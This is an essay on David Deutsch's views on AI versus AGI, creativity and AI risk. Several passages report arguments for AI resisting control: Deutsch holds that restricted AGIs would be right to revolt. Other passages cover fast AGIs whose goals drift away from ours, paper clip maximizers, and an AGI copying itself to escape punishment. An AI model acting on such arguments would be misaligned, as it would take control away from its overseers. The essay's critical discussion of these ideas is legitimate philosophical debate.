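# David Deutsch's distinction between AI and AGI, and the risk from powerful AI that is not a person

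## What do critical rationalists mean by knowledge, creativity and a person?

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford who founded the field of quantum computation. His philosophical work builds on Karl Popper's theory of knowledge. He holds that a real artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person, and no more dangerous than people are, while present AI is obedient software and nothing like a person. Even if he is right about both, a machine that is not a person might still be capable enough to do great harm. Whether it could depends on what Deutsch means by a few ordinary words that he uses in unusual senses, including "knowledge", "creativity" and "person".

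### Conjecture and criticism

Critical rationalism is Popper's theory that people never derive knowledge from data. They guess, criticise the guesses by argument and experiment, and keep what survives. Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, uses the night sky as an example. The eye receives dots of light, which don't contain the idea of a white-hot sphere a million kilometres wide, so somebody had to think of such spheres before any observation could count for or against them. Anaxagoras guessed around 450 BC that the stars were distant suns, according to *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020). The paper also notes that Popper left it to psychologists to explain how people come up with conjectures. This gap is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a mind, and Deutsch does not claim to have filled it.

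According to the rival account, induction, people see the same thing happen many times, extrapolate, and grow more confident each time the pattern holds. Deutsch thinks this fails even as a description of how people gain knowledge. Most scientific knowledge concerns things that no one has experienced, such as a billion years or the core of a star, and physicists predicted the first atomic explosion before anyone had seen one. People also need a theory to know which experiences count as repetitions. An astronaut may see a sunrise every ninety minutes, and someone who watches the sun come up in a mirror does not count two sunrises. Deutsch had seen years beginning with "19" for thousands of days in a row, but he was not surprised when they began with "20", because he knew how calendars work.

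Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected to the calendar example in a thread called *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. A program that had seen only years beginning with "19" would guess wrong, but one that had also seen how digits roll over could get 2000 right. One commenter cited Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every possible hypothesis and weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the data. The objection looks fair as a criticism of the example, but it does less to weaken the claim behind it. In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the rule for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in, can choose among guesses or fine-tune them but cannot generate a new one. A defender of Solomonoff induction can rightly answer that a list of every possible hypothesis leaves nothing to generate,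 but the whole difficulty is then to find a good one in the time available, and the commenter who cited the scheme concedes that it needs faster methods.

### Explanatory knowledge

The guesses that matter most to Deutsch are explanations. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of how and why something happens, not just a rule that works. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, describes a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves, and how that accounts for whatever needs explaining. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for that thing, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could be adjusted to fit anything. Myths about the seasons have this last fault, since one god could replace another without making the explanation any worse. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains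 the seasons through geometry, and changing any part of that explanation spoils the rest.

Scientists reject most theories on such grounds, without testing them. In *Opening Paragraphs*, the beginning of his book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this theory, but nobody bothers, because it comes with no explanation of how the grass would work.

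Deutsch accepts that no single experiment can overturn a theory, contrary to the popular picture of Popper, because the fault may lie in the experiment. *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (2011) raises this as an objection, but Deutsch's version of the method allows for it. A conflicting result makes a theory problematic, and scientists have grounds to drop the theory, tentatively, only when a rival explains the same things well. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, for example, the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. Deutsch also holds, more strictly than most working scientists would, that results that fit a theory lend it no support at all.

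He also sharply distinguishes explanation from prediction. He imagines an oracle that could predict the outcome of any experiment. Engineers could submit a design for a spaceship and learn that it would explode on take-off, but not why or how to prevent it. Deutsch adds that the oracle could not have supplied the design either.

### Evolution and people

Knowledge includes more than explanations, and it does not require a knower. Deutsch's paper *Constructor Theory* (2012) follows Popper and defines knowledge as information that tends to keep itself in existence once it has a physical form in a suitable environment. Genes are knowledge in this sense. Despite mutation, an organism's DNA causes raw materials to become another organism with the same genes, without anything in the organism understanding how.

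In *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), an interview, Naval names biological evolution and humans as two systems that create knowledge, and Deutsch says they differ because evolution has no foresight. Variation comes before selection, and every step towards an adaptation has to be a viable organism. The bombardier beetle squirts boiling water at its enemies, which could evolve gradually because squirting cold water is somewhat useful and squirting warmer water is a little more useful. No species has evolved the ability to make campfires, though many would have benefited from it, because a partly working campfire is useless. A person can imagine the finished fire and work through any number of useless stages to reach it. Deutsch told Nautilus that living things other than people have knowledge only of what affected whether some gene spread.

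The products of evolution can still be sophisticated, and some, such as viruses, are harmful. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a cat that jumps on a door handle to open the door, which looks very like a conjecture and a test. Deutsch replies with the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. He says the wolf's genes hold a program more sophisticated than anything in robotics at the time, but the wolf needs no creativity, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. That test cannot be quite right, because *Beyond Reward and Punishment* allows that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two copies of it would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. Deutsch makes a better argument when he tells Patel that a wolf can live through an adventure but cannot tell a story about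 one, and that telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

### The universality argument

Why should human thought be the last word, and not a stage that some machine will leave behind? Deutsch's answer starts from computer science.

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop comes very close to being one.
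2. A universal computer can emulate, as finely as anyone likes, whatever a physical object does. Brains are physical objects, so some program does what a brain does, and AGI must be possible.
3. Brains are themselves universal computers. A brain and a machine can therefore differ in speed and memory but not in the range of programs they can run, and people can add speed and memory by technology, as they have done since the invention of writing.
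4. People can already create explanations. If one lay beyond them, the obstacle would have to be speed, memory or some special organ of thought, and a special organ would only be one more computer, which an artificial part could replace.
5. A being that can create explanations can therefore reach any explanation in principle, and there is no higher kind of mind.

The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He argues that apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics, and that extraterrestrials might grasp things humans never could. Deutsch regards a form of knowledge creation beyond the human one as equivalent to the supernatural. Patel questions whether all humans are universal explainers, citing a national literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says they are, unless they have brain damage. In his view they lack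 software, meaning ideas, interests and a culture, and could in principle acquire it, as his own relatives acquired languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to emigrate. Patel counters with identical twins who grew up apart and whose IQ scores still match closely. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of the children might lead adults to treat them alike. He offers no evidence for this, and the reply is weak. But the twins do not refute him, because people could all be capable of understanding the same things and still show large, persistent differences in test scores.

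I think most critics would say the weaker step is the one from running a program to understanding something. A clerk with endless paper could carry out every step of a computation and have no idea what it was about. Deutsch needs the extra hardware to become part of the person's thinking, as his artificial organ would, so that the one who understands is an enlarged human and not the clerk. Technology can equalise speed and memory, but the argument doesn't show that people will have that technology by the time they need it.

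### Creativity and persons

By creativity, Deutsch means the ability to create new explanations, including new goals and new standards for judging ideas. He does not count novelty alone as creativity. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls a computer-written poem about electrons pretty creative, and Deutsch answers that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

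Pinker also asks why a creative machine would have to be able to change its goals. It might need to be able to consider any idea to find a new cure, and still keep the single goal of finding it. Deutsch replies that nobody in 1900 would have listed uranium among the things to think about when trying to generate electricity, and a machine that could not think of uranium would have got stuck. He believes that a machine unable to change its values would get stuck too. An inventor deciding whether to pursue steam or sunlight needs values to choose by, and must be able to change them. This argument works well for intermediate goals but less well for the final one, because an inventor can give up on steam and still want electricity. Deutsch would not accept the distinction. He writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that objectives are ideas like any others, and that a thinker creates and revises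 them as part of the search.

Anything with this ability is a universal explainer, and Deutsch calls it a person. His 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School treats personhood as a matter of fact. It argues that the ability to explain sets people apart, and that requiring them to be made of carbon as well would be racist. Since every such being must create explanations by conjecture and criticism, ideas such as culture, morality and disobedience apply to all of them. Pinker doubts that a machine that solves problems must be conscious, however general its powers. Deutsch thinks a brain only computes, so a program with the full range of human thought would have feelings too. They don't resolve the disagreement, and Pinker believes the question is undecidable.

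### Two senses of AGI

Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a program that is a universal explainer and therefore a person. The AI industry uses it to mean a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, whether or not it is a person. Pinker's description in Walker's dialogue, a simulacrum of a human "or way better", is close to the industry's meaning.

If a company starts selling a program next year that keeps accounts, writes software and drafts contracts better than most professionals, always for whatever purpose the customer types in, then "AGI is near" is true today in the industry's sense. It may well be false in Deutsch's sense, and the program would be no evidence for it, because he holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to a summary of one of his talks in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. He argues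 that a chess engine improves by considering fewer possibilities, whereas an AGI has to consider more. He told Naval that he would begin to take a program seriously if it refused to play chess, said it preferred tennis and demanded a body, when nobody had put that in its specification. So when Deutsch says he sees no sign of AGI, he is not making a forecast about programs like the one described above.

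### Optimizers and agents

Discussing that program requires terms that apply whether or not it is a person. One such term is "optimizer", a system that searches possible actions or outputs for those that score highest by some criterion. A chess engine is an optimizer whose criterion is winning. It has a goal only in the sense that Pinker says a thermostat has one, meaning a state the mechanism works towards. Deutsch readily calls the thermostat a non-creative system.

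One LessWrong commenter held that creativity is just search, which would make people optimizers as well. Deutsch also describes a person's quest for understanding as a search through a vast space of ideas, but he writes that it has no predetermined objective. His distinction depends on where the search's criterion comes from, not on how good the search is.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, with little human direction between steps. This definition also applies whether or not the system understands anything.

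A non-creative optimizer neither creates explanations nor chooses its own goals in Deutsch's sense, but it may still be very capable. For example, a program could generate millions of spaceship designs, test each with Deutsch's oracle, and keep whichever flew best, without any explanation of why it flew. If it guessed blindly, it would probably never find a design that worked. Its success would depend on how well people, or earlier rounds of the search, had narrowed down the designs worth trying.

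## Why does Deutsch call present AI the opposite of AGI?

Deutsch thinks AI has always improved by narrowing what a program will try, and that the field has therefore been heading away from AGI. A summary of his Cambridge talk from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence includes the line "Qua computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI." To justify "opposite", a much stronger word than "different", he has to show that whatever makes a program better as AI would make it worse as an AGI.

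He argues for this in *Creative Blocks* (2012), the essay that the Oxford Martin School carries in abridged form, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers write ordinary software, AI included, to meet a criterion that they fix beforehand.
2. Such a program improves by spending less effort on anything that doesn't help to meet the criterion.
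3. Nobody can know beforehand which ideas a new problem will require, or which goals and standards a thinker will have to change in order to solve it.
4. A program that can solve such problems must therefore have every idea open to it, and must set its own criteria.
5. So the narrowing that improves an AI would destroy an AGI.

### The chess engine

Deutsch's main example of narrowing is chess. Every chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and an engine has to find one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big for any computer to search completely. Deutsch writes that every improvement from Alan Turing's first design in 1948 to the engines of 2019 came from confining the program's search more tightly to branches likely to lead to that unchanging goal.

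A person playing chess can choose to lose, drop a winning line because another looks more interesting, or invent a new game. She may get better at chess because she enjoys it, and she may bring ideas to it from her other interests. An AGI could do all of this. A chess engine can't, because its programmers designed out the capacity to consider such things. They were right to do so for their purposes, because a program that spent time considering whether to play would have less time to find the checkmate.

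Taken literally, "every improvement" is too strong, because faster processors also made engines better by letting them examine more positions. But those positions all belong to the same tree, and the engine scores them by the same goal, so searching longer would never lead it to the idea of a different game.

Deutsch thinks a present-day AI, such as a chess engine, has no wider mind to cripple, so giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but harms nobody. By contrast, he compares building an AGI that is compelled to play chess to raising a child to lack the mental capacity to choose a path in life.

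### TOM and DATA

Elementary introductions to computing describe the computer as a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron. Deutsch thinks the phrase fits every program written so far, because none has any idea what it is doing or why. He wants an AGI to be a DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application. Giving a TOM more functions does not turn it into a DATA. "Obedient" here means that the program's criterion of success comes from outside it. An obedient program may still fail to do what its owner wants.

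Deutsch asks for disobedience from an AGI because programmers can't specify in advance the new explanations it should create. For a program that converts temperatures, they can state the right output for every input. In a passage of *Creative Blocks* that readers on LessWrong quote and dispute, he imagines giving programmers a list of every acceptable explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. A program that printed one of them would have discovered nothing, because whoever wrote the list already had the explanation. He concludes that nobody can specify the ability to create new explanations in the way that programmers specify everything else a program does.

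One of the LessWrong readers answered that a specification needn't be a list. A program could, if inefficiently, generate hypotheses at random, work out what they imply and check them against existing data, all inside the computer. This is a correct reply to the dark matter example, since a programmer can write a test that recognises the factors of a large number without knowing them. But an explanation can fit the data without being good. Stories about any number of different gods would fit the seasons. The program would also need a criterion for picking out good explanations, and Deutsch follows Popper in holding that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. Deutsch's own standard, that a good explanation is hard to vary, takes judgement to apply.

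He makes a related point in Walker's dialogue with Pinker. An algorithm, in the strict mathematical sense, must halt once it has computed its function. Thinking need not halt or produce an answer to the question that started it. If someone asks Deutsch to solve a physics problem, he may come back in a year with a solution, say that the problem is insoluble, or say any of infinitely many other things. He is happy to call himself a computer program, but not an algorithm.

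Programmers can't train a program to meet a criterion that nobody can state. Deutsch writes that the method of defining a testable objective and training a program towards it "will have to be dropped". He imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject with an exam. A pupil who studied and passed would be obeying the teacher. He makes the same objection to instilling values by reward. In another passage that LessWrong readers quote from *Creative Blocks*, he describes a model in which experience reinforces some values and extinguishes others, and calls it suitable for most programming but "hopeless for AGI".

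Deutsch also doesn't trust the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. The test needs a judge who can already think, and he sees no reason to suppose that a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person. He shares Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he doesn't think that helps anyone to build it.

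Natural selection is an exception to this argument. It favours whatever spreads genes, which is about as fixed as a criterion can be, and yet it produced people. A LessWrong commenter makes this point in reply to a reader who had explained why Deutsch doubts that evolutionary programs could lead to AGI. Deutsch's own history of the mind also supports it. He holds that creativity evolved because it helped our ancestors to pick up the culture around them, and that people only used it to innovate much later. So selection for one ability produced a far more general one as a by-product. He even considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world, and he objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might produce a static culture, not that it couldn't succeed. He can fairly say that thought has started only once in the known universe, and that nobody has a good reason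 to expect training on some other task to repeat the accident. But that makes it improbable that training will produce AGI, which is a weaker claim than that training is the opposite of what AGI needs.

### Uranium and fixed values

Following Hume, Pinker treats a system's goals as independent of its intelligence, and he asks why a powerful machine with suitable goals couldn't serve people happily for ever. Deutsch replies that he wouldn't call such a machine general. He says people can build a very powerful computer whose program does one thing, or ten, but if they want it to be creative, "then it can't be obedient".

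Deutsch argues for this with the example of uranium. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity, and had limited its thinking to keep it under control, they would have had no reason to let it consider uranium. He chose 1900 because physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a lot of energy, but even then nobody would have expected uranium to be the answer. He adds that the knowledge people needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and how to solve crossword puzzles. He thinks small advances depend on such surprises as well as great ones, because small advances always run into a dead end too.

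Deutsch says a creative machine must also be free to change its values. Pinker's doubt about whether this has to include its final goal still applies.

The uranium example shows that designers shouldn't forbid ideas, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't forbid actions. A machine could be free to think of uranium and still have to ask before it built a reactor, as human engineers do. Deutsch would probably answer that a machine that can have any idea can also have the idea of not asking. He writes that nobody can prove, without running an AGI, what it will never think. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee of obedience, but it doesn't make an obedient creative machine "contradictory", as Deutsch calls it.

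Pinker also points out that some narrowing is unavoidable. Even chess has more possible states than the most powerful computer could consider, and the space of possible medical cures or energy systems is larger still, so an unrestricted search may find little. Deutsch says he isn't sure that letting a machine explore freely would work better than confining it to a predetermined set of ideas, and that human societies do neither. Since the Enlightenment, they have relied on what Popper called traditions of criticism, in which people may propose any idea and others may criticize it.

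### Language models

Deutsch published both essays before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained first to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and then to give useful answers. Deutsch likes such programs, and says on *Strange Loop*, a podcast from the AI company Sana, that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. He thinks they are going in "a great direction", but one that is almost the opposite of the direction toward AGI. In December 2025 he told Angus Colwell of *The Spectator* that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to it. He said that they can seem human, but that people also anthropomorphise their pets.

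During the podcast, Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president, asked Deutsch whether the simplest explanation is that AI works as people do, since developers loosely copied the biological neuron and the result now produces what looks very like human work. Deutsch answered that a lot of what people do isn't creative either. When he adds 357 to 753 in his head, he is mindlessly carrying out a task with a well-defined objective. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps conjecturing about it while working on it. A program could therefore match a great deal of human output without conjecturing as the gardener does.

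The reply is good, but it implies that if people spend much of their working lives applying existing knowledge, a program that can do only that can do much of their work. Deutsch doesn't dwell on this consequence, though he does expect AI to speed up progress greatly, as printing and the internet did.

In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that if Mozart had lived, his next great work would have been recognisably his, but an AI could not have synthesised it from the existing works. To compose it, a program would have to conjecture what Mozart was trying to do, and then do something that was good in a new way. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …*, an essay that applies Deutsch's ideas to language models, says more bluntly that these models remix their training text and never originate an explanation.

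Deutsch is more careful than this about remixing. Naval asked him to put to rest the idea that creativity is just mixing things together, and he objected only to the word "just". He said nobody could find the moment of creativity by watching an architect at a drawing board through a microscope. Each step might look like joining earlier ideas, yet the skyscraper was not already there when people were banging rocks together. But if we can't see creativity in an architect's individual steps, then failing to see it in a program's steps doesn't show that the program lacks it. Both critics and defenders of language models have to look at what the whole process produces.

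### The test that Sam Altman proposed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put a case of this kind to Deutsch on 24 September 2025, while on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman's host asked him about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

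Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one. Its output would still look like a language model's, but the solution would be real. Deutsch accepted this as a sign of AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI …* presents his answer as agreement on a definitive test, while The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports only that he would find it convincing evidence. The milder version fits better with his remark to Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is.

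The story matters to Deutsch at least as much as the physics. The Decoder reports him as saying that we know people to be general intelligences by telling their story, and that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A program that solved quantum gravity because a user had typed in the problem would not have shown that it could choose a problem itself. By the same reasoning, high scores on standard tests should count for little. When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of at least 87.5 per cent on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, an essay full of praise for Deutsch's book, took this as a sign of "sparks" of AGI. But somebody else had fixed the right answers to the puzzles beforehand, and a TOM can satisfy that sort of criterion.

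A language model's story is hard to rely on because a model can easily produce a fluent account of why it chose a problem even if it made no choice. Altman stipulated that the solution was real, which physicists could check, but he didn't say how anyone would check the story.

Deutsch's answer is also in tension with what he says on *Strange Loop*. Asked there what would be a sign of AGI, he says it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in the machine, and that others could then write the program. Perhaps he means only that he expects the theory to come first. But if GPT-8 could convince him, AGI could come from work that he says goes in almost the opposite direction, without anyone having understood it in advance.

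Windows Central also objects to the test, arguing that a system could work out quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects, and so might not be general at all. Deutsch can easily answer this, because by generality he means the ability to reach any idea and criticise it, not mastery of many subjects. One truly new explanation is better evidence of that ability than competence at a thousand familiar tasks. This implies that a system could do those tasks well without being general in his sense.

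### The case without a name

The chess engine is narrow in two ways. It considers few continuations for a given goal, and it can have only one goal. A language-model agent is also narrow in how it pursues a task, because its training has steered it away from almost all possible strings of words and towards the few that are likely to help. But users can give it an enormous variety of tasks, such as writing software or answering letters, without changing the program. Developers have made such systems broader while keeping them obedient, at least in the sense that the task still comes from outside the system.

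Sorting programs by how much they can do, and by whether they create explanations, gives four cases:

| | Not creative in Deutsch's sense | Creative in Deutsch's sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow in what it does** | A thermostat, or a chess engine, which is Deutsch's main example of AI | Impossible, if Deutsch is right that a creative system with fixed limits gets stuck |
| **General in what it does** | A language-model agent, as Deutsch sees it. **He has no separate name for this case** | A human being, or an AGI in Deutsch's sense |

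Deutsch could object that "AI" already names this case, but his argument uses the word in two senses. If "AI" means every program that is not a person, then AI and AGI cover all the possibilities, but only by definition, and the label doesn't describe what the AI programs are like. It applies equally to a thermostat and to an agent that can run a company's accounts. If "AI" instead means a program confined to one small task, such as a chess engine, the term describes those programs well but leaves out the agents. Deutsch moves from the second sense to the first when he draws conclusions about all AI from how chess engines improved.

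Deutsch knows that a program can be more general than a chess engine without being an AGI. He told Pinker that universal computation guarantees a program for an AGI "or for being whatever you want that's less than an AGI", and he has himself mentioned a program that does ten things. He shows little interest in how many things such a program could do. For his purposes that is reasonable, since a program that does ten thousand things as instructed is no closer to being a person than one that does ten. Anyone who wants to know what such a program might do to the world needs a separate term for it, such as "non-creative optimizer".

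### Does generality come in degrees?

Many people would say the table's right-hand column draws too sharp a distinction. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans says that dogs, chimpanzees and octopuses also have, "on some scale", the thing that people have and a drill lacks. On this view, a language-model agent might have a little of what Deutsch calls creativity, and later models might have more. AI and AGI would then differ only in degree, and progress in AI would also be progress towards AGI.

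Deutsch replies that universality is all or nothing, and he uses the computer as his model. A computer that lacks some elementary operation can perform only certain computations, however fast it runs, whereas a universal one can be improved only in speed and memory. He told Pinker that washing machines half a century ago ran on a custom circuit that could do nothing else, and that they now contain a universal computer because it is cheaper. He expects the ability to explain to be all or nothing too. *Creative Blocks* states that a program lacking even one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people would not be an AGI. It also argues that, since humans can explain and apes can't, the ability must come from the relatively tiny number of genetic differences between them, so a single idea might be all that is missing.

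A LessWrong commenter found a flaw in the genetic argument. Suppose intelligence needs four ingredients, and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth may take up very little DNA and still be useless without the other three, which machines may not have. A small genetic difference between two species therefore doesn't show that intelligence arrives all at once, or that one idea would be enough to produce it.

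The comparison with computers also has a weakness. Universality is a well-understood mathematical property in computation, but it is only a conjecture for explanation, and Deutsch himself says nobody yet knows what kind of program has it. He may be right, and a system that can reach any explanation does differ in kind from one that falls even slightly short.

Even so, universality is a poor guide to how much a system will do. According to Deutsch, people were universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years, yet in a typical generation nobody invented anything. Their societies punished novelty so effectively that adults "had in effect been reduced to AIs". Likewise, a system that is not universal may still achieve a great deal before it reaches its limits. The machine of 1900 that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power, but it might have built coal-fired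 power stations all over the world.

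## What does Deutsch's reassurance about AGI cover?

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch writes that AGIs could be "very dangerous", exactly as humans are, and he expects some of them to become criminals and enemies of civilisation. In Sam Harris's podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), he says that humans might need to misuse their knowledge only once to end the whole project of humanity. But he denies that AGIs would add a new kind of danger, and he calls the belief that they would be more dangerous than humans racist.

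In that conversation Deutsch says "AI" where he usually says "AGI". He means a creative program, and therefore a person, but a listener could easily think his reassurance covered every AI system. Some of his reasons concern upbringing, rights and moral argument, which work only on a person. The others, about hardware and the pace of experiments, may apply to other systems too.

### Upbringing

Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child. He holds that people who belong to an open society, one whose members are free to criticise and change it, have no inherent tendency to violence. He sees no reason why an AGI that grew up among mostly decent citizens would in general turn against them. In Walker's dialogue with Pinker, he estimates that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. In a world of eight billion people, that would be about eighty. He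 thinks people could do even better with AGIs, because the makers of the first one will have a stake in society's survival and will know they are doing something new. He would also want to adjust the law beforehand, including education law.

The figure is a guess, and it describes human children, who all start with much the same bodies and instincts. Harris asked whether Deutsch assumed that designers would model an AGI on people. Deutsch replied that they would have no alternative, since "we have no culture other than ours" to give it. Harris objected that people could still, if they were stupid enough, build a paper clip maximizer, the machine in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Deutsch conceded that no fundamental principle rules this out. He said our culture has ways of correcting errors that should stop anyone from doing it, but that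 they aren't perfect.

Harris then pointed out that Deutsch's claim about the universality of computation was very different from his claim about a good upbringing for AGIs. The first is supposed to be necessarily true, whereas people can achieve the second only if they make the right choices. Deutsch agreed, and said he found it plausible that they would succeed and also plausible that they wouldn't.

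Even this conditional reassurance applies only to something that can be brought up as a child is. As Deutsch describes learning, a child guesses what the adults around it mean and why they do what they do, and criticises those guesses until it has its own version of the culture. A program that creates no ideas can't do this. A defender of language models might answer that they have absorbed a great deal of culture from their training, and perhaps this does make them behave well. But we would have to find that out by studying training. Deutsch's argument gives no reason to expect it, because he doesn't believe that anyone acquires values by reward.

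### Rights and the slave revolt

Deutsch's one doom scenario begins with people who are too frightened of AGIs. He told Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021) that his main worry is that people will enslave AGIs. He imagines programmers adding code that extinguishes certain thoughts as soon as the main program begins to have them, such as thoughts about how many paper clips it could make today. This would make the AGI far less creative, but its remaining creativity would be just as dangerous as the programmers had feared, and the AGI would now have a legitimate moral reason to rebel. Slaves often do rebel, he says, and the outcome will be bad when they are potentially more powerful than their masters.

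Deutsch told Harris that AGIs in that position would be right to revolt. In Walker's dialogue he calls a slave revolt the most plausible route to AI doom, although he guesses people will not make the mistake that leads to it.

To avoid it, he would give AGIs the same rights as humans. He says on *Strange Loop* that the first thing an AGI would own is the computer it runs on. It could take a job, with the rights of an employee, and would have to pay for any extra computing power it wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that this could work, arguing that nobody can rely on the promises of a robot that can copy itself, because it has little to fear from prison or even from being taken apart. Deutsch answers that courts could fine an AGI, which would reduce its access to physical resources. Copying would also be expensive, because the AGI would have to share its possessions with the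 copy. He compares an AGI that makes a backup to escape punishment to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law already has ways of dealing with. He also thinks most people keep their promises because they are moral agents, not because they fear punishment.

None of this gives an AI that is not a person any reason to behave well, because it couldn't value its property or resent a fine. But Deutsch's objection to restricting an AGI doesn't apply to such a system either. He opposes shackles on an AGI because they wrong somebody, and because the victim may fight back. Neither reason applies to a program like Siri. His argument against enslaving AGIs is therefore not an argument against limiting what today's AI agents may do, watching them closely, or switching them off.

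People would still have to know which kind of system they were dealing with. If they mistook a person for a mere program, they would be keeping a slave. They might also give property and freedom of action to an optimizer that is not a moral agent, because they took it for a person. If Deutsch is right about language models, Blake Lemoine has already mistaken a program for a person. Lemoine, whose case Pinker raised with Deutsch, lost his job after declaring that a language model called LaMDA was sentient. Deutsch expects people to know an AGI when they see one, but Lemoine thought he had seen one, or something close to it.

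### Moral argument

Deutsch doesn't expect an AGI with a good upbringing and full rights to go on to want something terrible, because he thinks moral knowledge grows in the same way as factual knowledge, by conjecture and criticism. On this view, a mind that can improve its physics can also improve its values. He told Harris that even a creative machine that wasn't conscious, which he finds rather implausible, would need a morality to make decisions. An AGI would start with our morality, as a teenager does, and change it where it thought the change was an improvement.

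Deutsch objects that the story of the paper clip maximizer assumes a system's most basic values can't be changed by anything within it. People are born with desires and fears, but they start revising them at once. Some choose celibacy, and parachutists turn an inborn fear of heights into a pleasure because they know that the parachute will probably save them. Harris added that hardly any man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, though nothing would spread his genes better. By the same reasoning, an AGI that began with a passion for paper clips could ask whether that passion was a good one.

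But it might give the wrong answer. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and a clever being with appalling goals seems to be an example. The host of the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* found Deutsch's views on AI risk puzzling and invited him to explain them. They spent over an hour on moral questions, including whether the values of AGIs and humans would converge, how anyone can test a moral theory, and the orthogonality thesis in connection with Hitler. Hitler is hard to explain for anyone who expects values to converge, because he was a person in Deutsch's sense and grew up in European culture.

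Deutsch told Cowen about the monument in the centre of Oxford to people who chose to be burnt at the stake over a point of doctrine. He used it as an example of how people can defy their instincts for the sake of an idea, but he also thinks the idea they died for was false. If creative people can hold to a false idea even when it means death, a creative program presumably can too.

He doesn't deny this. On *Strange Loop* he says that because people are general-purpose explainers, there is no limit to the size of the errors they can make, and that humans have destroyed their own cultures many times. So he can't believe that intelligence automatically makes anyone good. His position makes most sense as the claim that a person's values are always open to correction, and that criticism tends to correct them in a society that allows it. This supports the conclusion that AGIs would be about as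 dangerous as humans, but not the stronger conclusion that a cleverer mind would be kinder.

Deutsch argues that a person can't have an unchangeable goal, but such goals are normal in programs that are not people. A chess engine, for example, can't be persuaded to stop trying to win. So even if he is right that a paper clip maximizer couldn't be a person, it might still be possible to build one. He separately argues that a mind forced to think along a single line gets worse at solving unforeseen problems, but that argument is about how much such a system could achieve, not what it would try to do.

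### Sharing the hardware

On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch responds to the fear that AGIs will think too fast for us by arguing that a fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

Harris pressed him with the example of artificial teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. Each week they would do about 20,000 years of thinking, and their goals could drift far from ours before anyone noticed. Deutsch replied that before they had done 20,000 years of thinking they would have done one year, and would want to take us along with them. While they were only five years ahead, he said, people could adopt their ideas if those ideas were better than ours, and argue with them if they weren't. Harris said that this might take minutes. Deutsch answered that machines that could do it in years would come before ones that could do it in minutes,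 and that by then people would have add-ons for their own brains.

Deutsch called it a bit implausible that building a superhuman AI would turn out to be easier than connecting a computer to a brain. If it did happen, he said, the difference between its values and ours would be like the difference between us and our descendants 20,000 years from now, whose way of life might horrify us without being wrong. Harris thought it would be worse, because we would still be alive when the machines decided they had a better use for our atoms.

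Harris has the stronger argument here, since nothing guarantees that the brain add-ons will arrive before the fast machines. Deutsch's slave revolt also requires the machines to be ahead of the add-ons at least for a while, since he says the slaves might be more powerful than their masters.

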